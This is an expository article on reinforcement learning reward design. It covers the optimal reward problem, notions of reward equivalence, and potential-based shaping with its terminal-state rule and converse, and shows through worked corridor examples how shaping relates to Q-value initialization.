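# Non-unique optimal rewards and the reward changes that preserve an agent's performance

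## Designer rewards, agent rewards and why the best agent reward is not unique

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting over many steps. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to maximize the total reward. The agent's designer has to supply the reward function, the rule that turns events into these numbers, and usually writes it to express directly what he or she wants, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 for anything else.

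That one function then both measures how well the agent has done and steers what the agent does. A designer can instead use a different function for each purpose. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning but also rewards it for taking the opponent's queen, because wins alone are very sparse feedback. The designer reward, R_O, is the function by which the designer judges the agent, and the agent reward, R, is the function from which the agent learns or plans.

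Once the agent's reward R is separate from the designer's, the designer has to choose R, and there is rarely a single right choice. Many changes to a reward don't change how an ideal agent behaves. But when a real agent has limited time or memory, or can look only a few steps ahead, some of these changes make it learn much faster and others prevent it from making any progress.

### States, policies and values

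The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a set of states, a set of actions and a distribution from which the starting state is drawn. A transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each such transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

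A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now contributes 0.81. A policy π is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. J(π) is the return that π earns on average from the start. The value function V^π(s) is the average return from state s onwards, and the action value Q^π(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes a in s and follows π after that. The two functions fit together:

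Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') ]

where E is the average over the next states that τ allows. The largest action values that any policy can achieve are written Q*(s, a). An action is optimal in s if it maximises Q*(s, a), and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions, in every state. At least one optimal policy always exists. Often there are many, since wherever two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal too.

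In a simple example, a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, with food in C. The agent starts in A, and in A and B it can step forward or wait. Reaching C gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and everything else gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, stepping forward is worth 1 in B and 0.9 in A, while waiting once in A first reduces the latter to 0.81. The only optimal policy is to step forward in both cells.

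Q-learning, the algorithm in much of the early work on this subject, keeps a table of estimates of Q*. After each step it moves the entry for the state and action just tried a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', b), the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action b with the highest estimate. With enough experience and a suitably shrinking α, the table converges to Q*, but until then the agent acts on its current estimates. A planning agent instead uses a model of τ to work out the consequences of its actions some number of steps ahead, and ignores anything later. A limited agent ("bounded" in the literature) cannot reach the best policy for its reward because its time, data, lookahead, memory or model is restricted.

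### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of agent reward into an optimisation problem, with evolution in the role of the designer. Evolution fixes what an animal finds rewarding, the animal learns from those rewards during its life, and what counts in the end is its fitness. An optimal reward is then one that gives the highest average fitness over some distribution of environments. Sorg restated the problem for a human designer and a single environment. Nothing is lost by that, since a distribution of environments amounts to one environment with a random draw at the beginning. In Sorg's notation:

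R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ U_RO(h) ], with h drawn from M⟨G(R)⟩

M is the environment, including its chance events. G is the agent's full procedure for turning experience into actions, including its learning rule, exploration and planning depth. Only the reward is left unspecified, and G(R) is the agent with reward R. M⟨G(R)⟩ denotes running this agent in M, and h is the resulting history, the full sequence of observations and actions. U_RO(h) is the sum, average or discounted sum of the designer reward over h, whichever the designer cares about. E averages over chance, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer may choose from. The designer score of R is E[U_RO(h)].

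R appears in this formula only inside the agent, and the designer doesn't count how much of it the agent collects. R can therefore be quite unlike R_O. In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, fitness came only from eating, but the best of the 3,240 rewards they tried also penalised thirst. R can also depend on the history and so change as the agent learns. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards that adapted to the learner's current policy brought it to optimal behaviour significantly faster than fixed rewards did.

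If 𝓡 contains R_O, the best score in 𝓡 cannot be lower than the score of R_O, because R_O is one of the candidates. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this an immediate consequence of the definition, and it holds for any agent and any environment. Sorg adds that it holds even when the agent and the designer add up rewards differently, for example when only the agent discounts. Whether the best reward scores strictly higher than R_O depends on the agent. If the agent already maximises the designer's return when it receives R_O, no other reward can do better, so designing a separate reward can help only when the agent is limited.

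The guarantee is easy to obtain, but it applies only to the true maximum of a true average, while in practice designers search part of 𝓡 and estimate scores from a handful of noisy runs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Metoyer trained PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, in small grid worlds on the task reward plus a bonus for four generic events, such as picking something up, and searched over the parameters of the bonus. Setting all four weights to zero gives back the task reward, so R_O was in the set. The three best candidates from the main search method had scored about 0.7, and all three dropped by 0.10 to 0.18 when Metoyer retrained with fresh random seeds. Metoyer interprets this as a winner's curse, in which choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates that scored well partly by luck.

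The guarantee also holds only in the environment M where the designer compares the rewards. When Metoyer added a free action that reset the agent's internal needs, the average success rate during training with the chosen reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136 on one task, lower than with the task reward R_O alone. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the extra action changed M, but a designer who had relied on the guarantee would have been worse off.

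### Why the optimum is a set

The equals sign in front of the argmax is a convenience, since more than one reward can maximize the designer score. That score depends on R only through the histories that G(R) produces, so if two rewards make the agent act the same way and one is optimal, the other is too.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the fact that different rewards can perform equally well. Their planning agent computes the value of each action a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the action with the highest value. Doubling the reward doubles all these values, so the agent still chooses the same action. They could therefore search only reward parameters of length one without losing anything, because every other non-zero setting is a scaled copy of one of these.

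The size of the set of optimal rewards depends on the agent. A planner with depth 0 values every action at 0 and moves at random whatever its reward, so every reward in 𝓡 is optimal for it. An agent that always finds an optimal policy does as well as possible with R_O, and equally well with every other reward that has the same optimal policies. In Sorg and colleagues' foraging task, R_O was as good as any other reward once the planning depth reached 8, the lookahead needed to see the food from everywhere. For agents between these extremes, some rewards are better than others, but more than one is still optimal. If 𝓡 is a short list of candidates, it may contain a single best reward, though typically only because the list leaves out equivalent rewards.

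### Four kinds of equivalence

"These two rewards are equivalent" can mean at least four things.

- They have the same optimal policies: in every state the same actions maximise Q*.
- They order all policies alike: J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π'), for every pair of policies, good or bad.
- They are behaviour-equivalent for an agent G in M: the histories of G(R₁) and G(R₂) have the same probability distribution, from the first step of the agent's life to the last.
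- They are performance-equivalent for G in M: G(R₁) and G(R₂) get the same designer score.

Whether two rewards share optimal policies or a policy ordering depends only on the rewards, the transition function and the discount factor. Behaviour-equivalence also depends on the agent, and performance-equivalence depends on both the agent and the designer reward. The solutions of an optimal reward problem are the entire class of performance-equivalent rewards with the highest score in 𝓡.

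Two rewards that order all policies the same way have the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate note that the converse is false. In the corridor, suppose we subtract 1 from the agent's reward for every step it waits in B. Going straight to the food remains the only optimal policy, but the order of the other policies changes. "Wait in A for ever" and "go to B and wait there for ever" both had a return of 0, and now the second has a return of −9.

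*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that a change which preserves the optimal policies for every reward also preserves the order of all policies. If adding a term F to any reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, this must hold for the reward that is zero everywhere. All policies are optimal under that reward, so all must be optimal under F alone, which means that F gives each of them the same expected return C. Adding F to another reward therefore shifts every policy's return by C and keeps their order. The penalty for waiting in B is not such a term, because on its own it makes some policies worse than others.

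Behaviour-equivalence implies performance-equivalence for any designer reward, because identical histories have identical average scores. The reverse does not hold. Suppose there is a second helping of food at the same distance on the other side of A, and the designer values both equally. A competent agent rewarded only for the left-hand food will go in the opposite direction from one rewarded only for the right-hand food, but both will achieve the same score for the designer.

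Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each such equivalence as a partition of the space of all rewards into groups. One equivalence implies another when each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. Groups of rewards that order policies the same way fit inside groups that share the same optimal policies, and groups that produce the same behaviour fit inside groups that produce the same performance.

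The agent connects the two pairs. If it always finds an optimal policy and breaks ties in a fixed way, then rewards with the same optimal policies make it behave identically and earn the same score. A limited agent can behave differently under such rewards and earn different scores, as the corridor shows. The table below lists three agent rewards for the corridor, with R_O as the original. The last column gives the designer score of a planner that looks one step ahead and tosses a coin when actions tie.

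| Agent reward | Step A to B | Wait in A | Step B to C | Wait in B | Designer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Rewrite 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite 2 | −0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

All three order the policies identically. Rewrite 1 lowers the return of every policy from A by exactly 0.9, and Rewrite 2 does not alter those returns at all: going straight to the food earns −0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, as before. The planner sees none of this, because it compares only the next reward. Under the original it finds two zeros in A and dithers. Under Rewrite 1 it walks straight to the food. Under Rewrite 2 it compares −0.9 with 0 and never leaves A. (Both rewrites are cases of potential-based shaping, the best-known kind of change that preserves the policy ordering.)

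Two rewards that produce the same behavior do not necessarily rank policies the same way. A planner with depth 0, for example, behaves identically under a reward and its negative, which rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that, since practical learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering and not just which policies are optimal. If R orders policies as R_O does, then any improvement under R is also an improvement under R_O, even if the agent never reaches an optimal policy. But the ordering doesn't determine how close the agent gets to the optimum, which in the corridor is the difference between 0.90 and 0.

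Sorg noted in the thesis that many reward functions encode the same preference ordering but may lead to different behaviour, depending on the agent. This also applies to agents that learn. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) starts from the observation that many rewards induce the same optimal behaviour but some are quicker to learn from. In its small test environments, Q-learning learned the target behaviour faster from a penalty on every step than from a reward at the goal.

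## Reward changes that keep the optimal policies

A bonus that a designer adds by hand can easily change the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal. They forgot to penalise riding away, and the agent ended up circling the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row followed by a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Suppose the designer instead assigns the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and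 9, and adds the change in this number to the reward for each step. A step forward still gives 3 extra, but a step back now gives 3 less, so stepping forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did under the original reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. Let the potential Φ assign any number to each state, and add to the reward the term

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

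Then R' = R + F has the same optimal policies as R for any Φ and any transition function. Both rewrites in the three-cell corridor had this form. Rewrite 1 used potentials of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and Rewrite 2 used 0 for A and −1 for B. C had a potential of 0 in both.

### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted shaping rewards over these three steps are

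[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so they cancel. After n steps, the sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows. Over an infinite run, shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), no matter what the agent does.

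Since any state can play the part of s₀, this gives for every policy π

Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

and the same holds for the optimal action values Q*. Within a state, Φ(s) is the same number for every action. Subtracting it lowers all the action values equally, so the action that was best is still best.

Klassen presents another version of the proof, which needs no paths. Q* is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', b) ], where the maximum is over the next action b. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

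Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', b) − Φ(s')) ]

This is the Bellman equation for R', with Q* − Φ in place of Q*, so Q* − Φ is the optimal action value under R'.

Both arguments prove more than the theorem states. Shaping lowers every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, so it preserves the order of all policies, and a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best under R' also falls 0.01 short under R. The agent also cannot raise its total shaping reward by going round a loop, although single steps of the loop may carry positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

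### The rule for terminal states

The limit in the proof assumes that the run never ends. If it ends after N steps in state s_N, the shaped return is the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's actions determine both N and s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a small example that the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can reverse the agent's preferences. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter one of two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the first gives a return of 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with zero original reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

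The solution is to set Φ to 0 at whichever state ends the run. The shaping reward of the final step then cancels all the potential the agent has built up on the way. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the final step to 0 instead, but this only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before two goals can differ in potential as much as the goals do. The rule also covers runs that stop at a time limit. The state where such a run stops counts as terminal for that run and can keep its usual potential in others. Grześ adds that with several agents, potential left over at the end of a run can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

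The formal model does not need this rule. In that model, the agent never leaves a terminal state and receives a reward of 0 at every step. Shaping with a non-zero potential in a terminal state would add a reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s_N) at every further step. With discounting, these rewards add up to −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover exactly. In practice the run stops and the agent never receives them, so the leftover remains. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by defining potential-based shaping to require Φ = 0 at terminal states.

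### A worked example: the four-cell corridor

An agent moves along a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a goal after cell 4. It can step forward or back, and stepping back in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, every other step gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy is to walk straight to the goal, so the optimal values V* of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

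The potentials Φ = V* and Φ = −V* are both 0 at the goal. With Φ = V*, stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.1539, and stepping from cell 4 into the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The table lists all the rewards, with the step forward first and the step back second.

| Cell | V* | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = V* | Shaped with Φ = −V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.0729 | 0 / 0.0729 |
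| 2 | 0.81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.1539 | 0 / 0.1539 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.171 | 0 / 0.171 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / −0.19 | 2 / 0.19 |

With Φ = V*, a forward step has a reward of 0 and a backward step has a negative reward, so going forward is clearly optimal. The optimal value of every cell is now 0, and the reward for each step is minus the value lost by taking that step.

Stepping forward remains optimal under Φ = −V*, even though the agent earns something for every step back and nothing for a step forward until the last one. The optimal values are now V* − Φ = 2V*, or 1.458, 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for cells 1 to 4, and stepping forward achieves them. Stepping back once and then playing optimally yields only 1.3851, 1.4661, 1.629 and 1.81. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever earns 0.19 on every second step. Starting from cell 4, this gives a discounted return of exactly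 1, half of what the agent would get by entering the goal.

Forward is better than back by the same margins (0.0729, 0.1539, 0.171 and 0.19) under all three rewards, but learning from each can be very different.

The corridor also shows that the terminal-state rule is needed even with a single goal. If the four cells have a potential of 0 and the goal has a potential of −2, entering the goal earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent does better to stay out forever.

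### The converse

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when nothing is known about the transition function. If a term F(s, a, s') cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some Φ, there is a transition function and a reward for which adding F changes the optimal policies.

*Calculus on MDPs* explains why only potential-based shaping is sure to keep the optimal policies when the environment is unknown. Suppose that, for every state s, all infinite paths from s collect the same discounted total C(s) of the added reward F. Looking one step ahead gives C(s) = F(s, a, s') + γC(s'), so F is potential-based shaping with Φ = −C. A term of any other form must therefore give different totals to two paths from the same state. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot rule out that the agent can choose between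 them. If the original reward was zero everywhere, both paths were optimal, but adding F makes one worse than the other.

The converse concerns added terms only. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is safe as well, but the amount this adds depends on the reward it starts from. (Adding a constant does have the potential form, as long as runs never end.)

Designers usually know something about the environment. In a grid world, for example, they know that the agent moves only between neighbouring cells, and may be unsure only about where the walls are or how noisy the moves are. The 1999 converse does not apply here, because its proof relies on environments in which the agent can jump anywhere. *Calculus on MDPs* extends the converse to many such cases. It shows that potential-based shaping is still the only safe added term if, whenever a state might lead to either of two next states,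 the designer cannot rule out that one action leads to the first and a different action to the second.

### Changes that are safe in a known environment

If the designer knows the transition function τ, more changes become available. The first is S'-redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value for each state and action:

E[ R₂(s, a, s') ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s') ], averaging over the next states that τ allows

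Suppose the floor of cell 4 is slippery, so a step forward reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 4. The designer could set the reward to 1 for every attempt, to 1.25 for success and 0 for a slip, or even to 5 for success and −15 for a slip. The expected reward is 1 in each case, so each policy has the same action values under all three. Skalse and colleagues prove that S'-redistribution is the only change that preserves the action values of every policy. Their proof rearranges the equation for action values into E[R(s, a, s')] = Q^π(s, a) − γE[V^π(s')], which shows that the expected rewards determine the action values and vice versa. Impossible transitions don't affect the expected reward, so the designer can give them any reward.

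The weakness of S'-redistribution is that it depends on exact knowledge of τ. If the floor gets more slippery and the step succeeds only half the time, a reward of 1 per attempt still averages 1, but a reward of 5 for success and −15 for failure averages −5, and the agent will stop trying to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, an S'-redistribution of the original reward can be chosen to have any expected value under the new ones. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the proof that it preserves optimal policies doesn't use the transition function.

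Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a number c > 0. This multiplies every action value by c, so the actions with the largest value in each state stay the same.

The widest class consists of all optimality-preserving changes, those that leave the set of optimal policies the same in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues characterise it with a second function on states, Ψ. A change from R₁ to R₂ keeps the optimal policies exactly when some Ψ satisfies

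E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality if and only if a is optimal in s under R₁. In words, the designer first picks any number Ψ(s) he or she likes as the new value of each state. The new rewards must then be such that each action that used to be optimal delivers exactly this value, and every other action delivers less. How much less is up to the designer.

In every state, some action reaches Ψ(s) and none exceeds it. This is the Bellman equation for the optimal value under R₂, which has only one solution, so Ψ is that optimal value. The actions that reach Ψ(s) are therefore the optimal actions under R₂ and, by construction, under R₁ too. Conversely, if R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁, the condition holds with Ψ set to R₂'s optimal value function. The condition therefore covers every reward change that keeps the optimal policies, including changes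 that do not resemble shaping.

A bonus for each step forward in the original, non-slippery corridor is not potential-based, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by shuttling back and forth. With a bonus of 0.25, entering the goal from cell 4 is worth 1.25, while stepping back first and then heading for the goal is worth 0.9 × 1.375 = 1.2375. Forward is still the best action in all four cells, so the change is optimality-preserving. With a bonus of 0.3, entering the goal is worth 1.3 but shuttling forever is worth about 1.42, so the agent never enters the goal, like the bicycle rider. The best action changes at a bonus of about 0.268. A designer would have to solve the task first to know this, which makes the Ψ condition more useful for analysing rewards than for designing them.

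### Keeping the order of all policies

Changes that preserve the optimal policies can still reorder the other policies, as the waiting penalty did in the three-cell corridor. Skalse and colleagues left open which changes keep the entire order. Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state. In these environments, two rewards order all policies alike if and only if some sequence of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution turns the first into the second.

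These three changes keep the order of policies, and the following argument shows why no others do. J(π) is the sum over transitions of each transition's reward times the average number of times the policy makes that transition, with later occurrences discounted. So J is linear in these discounted counts, and two linear functions that rank all achievable counts alike can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor is positive scaling. The remaining difference is a reward term F that gives every policy the same return. Under F no action is better than any other, so E[F(s, a, s')] = V(s) − γE[V(s')] for every action, where V is the value function under F. F is therefore potential-based shaping with Φ = −V on average over next states, and any deviation from this average is S'-redistribution.

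In the corridor, the reward consists of eight numbers, one for each cell and action. Changes that preserve only the optimal policy can produce any eight numbers that make forward the only best action in each cell. Preserving the order of all policies is stricter and leaves only the four potentials and the scale free, five numbers in all.

*Calculus on MDPs* proves that if a term can be added to any reward without changing the optimal policies, it must give all policies the same return. By the theorem, the term must then be a combination of potential-based shaping and S'-redistribution. Knowing the transition function τ therefore adds only S'-redistribution to the designer's options.

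### Potentials that depend on the action or change over time

Designers often want to recommend actions as well as states. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on both, using the shaping term γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but the action values fall by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions in the same state. Suppose the potential is 0.5 for stepping forward in cell 4 of the corridor and 0 for everything else. If the agent otherwise walks straight to the goal, the value of stepping forward from cell 4 drops from 1 to 0.5 while the value of stepping back stays at 0.81, so the recommended action looks worse. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Bahrpeyma notes that this kind of advice must modify action selection to be sound.

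ADOPS, a method from Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), converts intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, into a form that keeps the optimal policies without having to be potential-based. Potential-based methods require the total discounted bonus to be independent of the agent's actions, but ADOPS allows it to depend on them. Forbes and colleagues prove that the method still preserves the set of optimal policies. They developed it for tasks with extremely rare rewards, such as the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

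This is consistent with the converse, which concerns fixed terms that must be safe in every environment. In any one environment, the converted bonus must still meet the Ψ condition, which means it must not raise an inferior action to the level of an optimal one or break a tie between two optimal actions. But a learning agent can only estimate which actions are optimal, so a correction based on those estimates is reliable only once they rank the actions correctly.

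Potentials can also change during training, for example because the designer bases them on value estimates that keep improving. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping term is

F_k(s, a, s') = γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s)

where Φ_k is the potential in force at step k. The agent must leave a state at the same potential at which it arrived. Suppose the potential of cell 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the agent is stepping into it. On arrival the agent should receive 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which cancels the discounted cost of leaving. If the designer uses the old potential for the arrival, the agent receives only 0.45, and visiting cell 3 costs it 0.36 for no reason connected with the task.

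Bahrpeyma lists the other conditions. The discount factor must be below 1, shaping must not change the environment or the task reward, and the potentials must be available when each transition happens. In tasks that never end, the potentials must also stay within fixed bounds over all states and times. In tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, and it is again usually set to 0.

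Many modern systems can easily break these conditions because they store past transitions and learn from them again later. If the system recomputes the arrival potential of a stored transition but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both with the current potential is better, since at any moment this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. But the shaped reward then changes whenever the potential does, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not cover how well the agent will learn from a changing reward.

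A harder case is a potential that depends on the agent's own value estimates or current policy. Bahrpeyma argues that any guarantee then applies to a larger process whose states include everything the potential depends on, and that one should not claim it for the original environment.

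## How potential-based shaping changes learning

Potential-based shaping does not change the margins between actions, so any effect it has on learning must come before the agent has learned those margins. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for an agent that keeps its action values in a table, shaping with a potential Φ has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial values.

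### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Two Q-learners have the same learning rate α. The first receives the shaped reward r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and starts with the table Q₀(s, a). The second receives the original reward r and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose for now that both go through the same sequence of states, actions and original rewards. Let ΔQ(s, a) be the total change the first learner has made to its entry for (s, a) since the start, and let ΔQ'(s, a) be the same for the second.

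The two totals are always equal, and the proof is by induction on the number of updates. Before the first update both are zero. Suppose they are equal so far and the next step leads from s to s' with action a. Q-learning moves the entry for s and a by α times an error, the target minus the current entry. For the second learner the error is

r + γ max [Q₀(s', b) + Φ(s') + ΔQ'(s', b)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ'(s, a)

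where the maximum is over the next action b. Φ(s') is the same for every b, so it can come out of the maximum:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', b) + ΔQ'(s', b)] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ'(s, a)

Since ΔQ' equals ΔQ, this is exactly the first learner's error. Both learners change the same entry by the same amount, and the totals stay equal. (If s' ends the run, the target is the reward alone, and the errors match only if Φ(s') is 0, as the terminal-state rule requires.)

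The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If both learners use the same rule for choosing actions, and that rule depends only on the differences between values within a state, their action probabilities are identical. They then have the same chance of every possible next experience, so we no longer need to assume that they share experiences. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, ε-greedy (take the best action, but with a small probability ε a random one) and Boltzmann softmax, which makes actions with higher values exponentially more likely. The result also holds for Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the policy it is following, and for other methods that update one estimate from the next.

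The original and shaped rewards are thus generally not behaviour-equivalent for the same Q-learner unless the designer changes its starting table to compensate. For small discrete tasks, Wiewiora advises leaving the reward unchanged and starting the table at Φ.

The four-cell corridor shows how much the starting values matter. A greedy learner starts in cell 1 with all values at 0 and breaks ties at random.

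- With the original reward, every value stays at 0 until the learner first enters the goal. It wanders for 20 steps on average, when 4 would do. This first success raises only the value of stepping forward from cell 4, so on the next run it still wanders through the first three cells.
- With Φ = V*, stepping forward always has a shaped reward of 0 and stepping back a negative one. After one step back in a cell, the value of going back there is below 0 and the learner never does it again. It reaches the goal within 11 steps on its first run and takes at most four backward steps in its whole life.
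- With Φ = −V*, stepping back in cell 1 earns 0.0729. If the learner happens to try this first, its value rises above that of stepping forward, and the learner stays in cell 1 for ever.

A learner that starts at V* already has the right value for the best action in each cell and only has to lower the others. A learner that starts at −V* gives lower values to cells closer to the goal, so acting greedily leads it away from the goal and keeps it from correcting those values. Random exploration would eventually get it to the goal, but this can take very long. Wiewiora cites a 1996 result by Koenig and Simmons on tasks with a goal to reach. If the starting values are too low, finding the goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than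 its estimated value and the agent moves on to the others.

### Where the equivalence stops

The argument fails for agents that use the absolute size of their values. For example, an agent that picks actions with probabilities proportional to their values will behave differently when every value in a state rises by Φ(s). If its two actions have values of 1 and 2, it takes the better one two-thirds of the time, but raising both values by 10 reduces that to about 52%. Capping value estimates at a maximum also breaks the equivalence.

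Neural networks are a bigger exception because they have no table entries to fill in. Their first estimates depend on random weights, and an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that part of the algebra still holds. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value V(s) of each state, and uses the errors r + γV(s') − V(s) to evaluate actions. If the critic's estimate under shaping is exactly V − Φ, these errors are the same as without shaping.

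But the critic has to learn V − Φ from what the agent observes, which can be easier or harder than learning V. If Φ is close to V, the critic has little left to learn. If Φ depends on something the agent cannot observe, such as its position on a map, the critic lacks the information it needs to predict V − Φ. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open and suggested that shaping might help agents that can represent states only crudely.

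### Matching the potential to the starting values

Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested Φ = V* as a particularly good potential, and in the corridor it worked almost perfectly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this depends on starting the values at 0. Suppose all values start at the same number Q_init. The first update of an action moves its value towards R' + γQ_init, where R' is the shaped reward. The value therefore rises if

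R' > (1 − γ)Q_init

and falls if R' is smaller. The learner will repeat an action whose value has risen and avoid one whose value has fallen, so good steps should lie above this threshold and bad ones below it.

If the values in the corridor start at 1, the threshold is 0.1. With Φ = V*, all shaped rewards are 0 or less, so the estimated values of even the correct actions fall, and the learner has to try everything repeatedly. If the values start at −1, the threshold is −0.1. Stepping back in cell 1 earns −0.0729, which is above the threshold, so the learner can settle on standing still. In a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*, Müller and Kudenko's Q-learner failed to converge within 100,000 steps when its values started at either 1 or −1. Starting from 0, it converged fast, but its performance took longer to stabilise because an optimal action it had already found was valued no higher than an untried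 one. Starting slightly below 0 avoids this because the value of an optimal action then rises the first time the learner takes it.

In deep reinforcement learning the designer cannot easily choose the starting values, so Müller and Kudenko change the potential instead. They subtract b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the run, without changing how the potential ranks these states. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where Q_init is the starting value and r is the usual reward per step, cancels the influence of both. They tested this in a grid world with a reward only at the goal, using a potential that rose steadily towards the goal and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching b led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

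The drawback appears at the end of the run, where the potential has to be 0. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, γ = 0.95 and the values start at 0. Then b is 1, all non-terminal potentials fall by 20, and any step that ends a run earns 20 more than before, even if the run ends because it hit the time limit. In Müller and Kudenko's grid world with such step penalties, some runs converged very quickly, while others kept returning to a cell where an earlier run had timed out and never learned to reach the goal.

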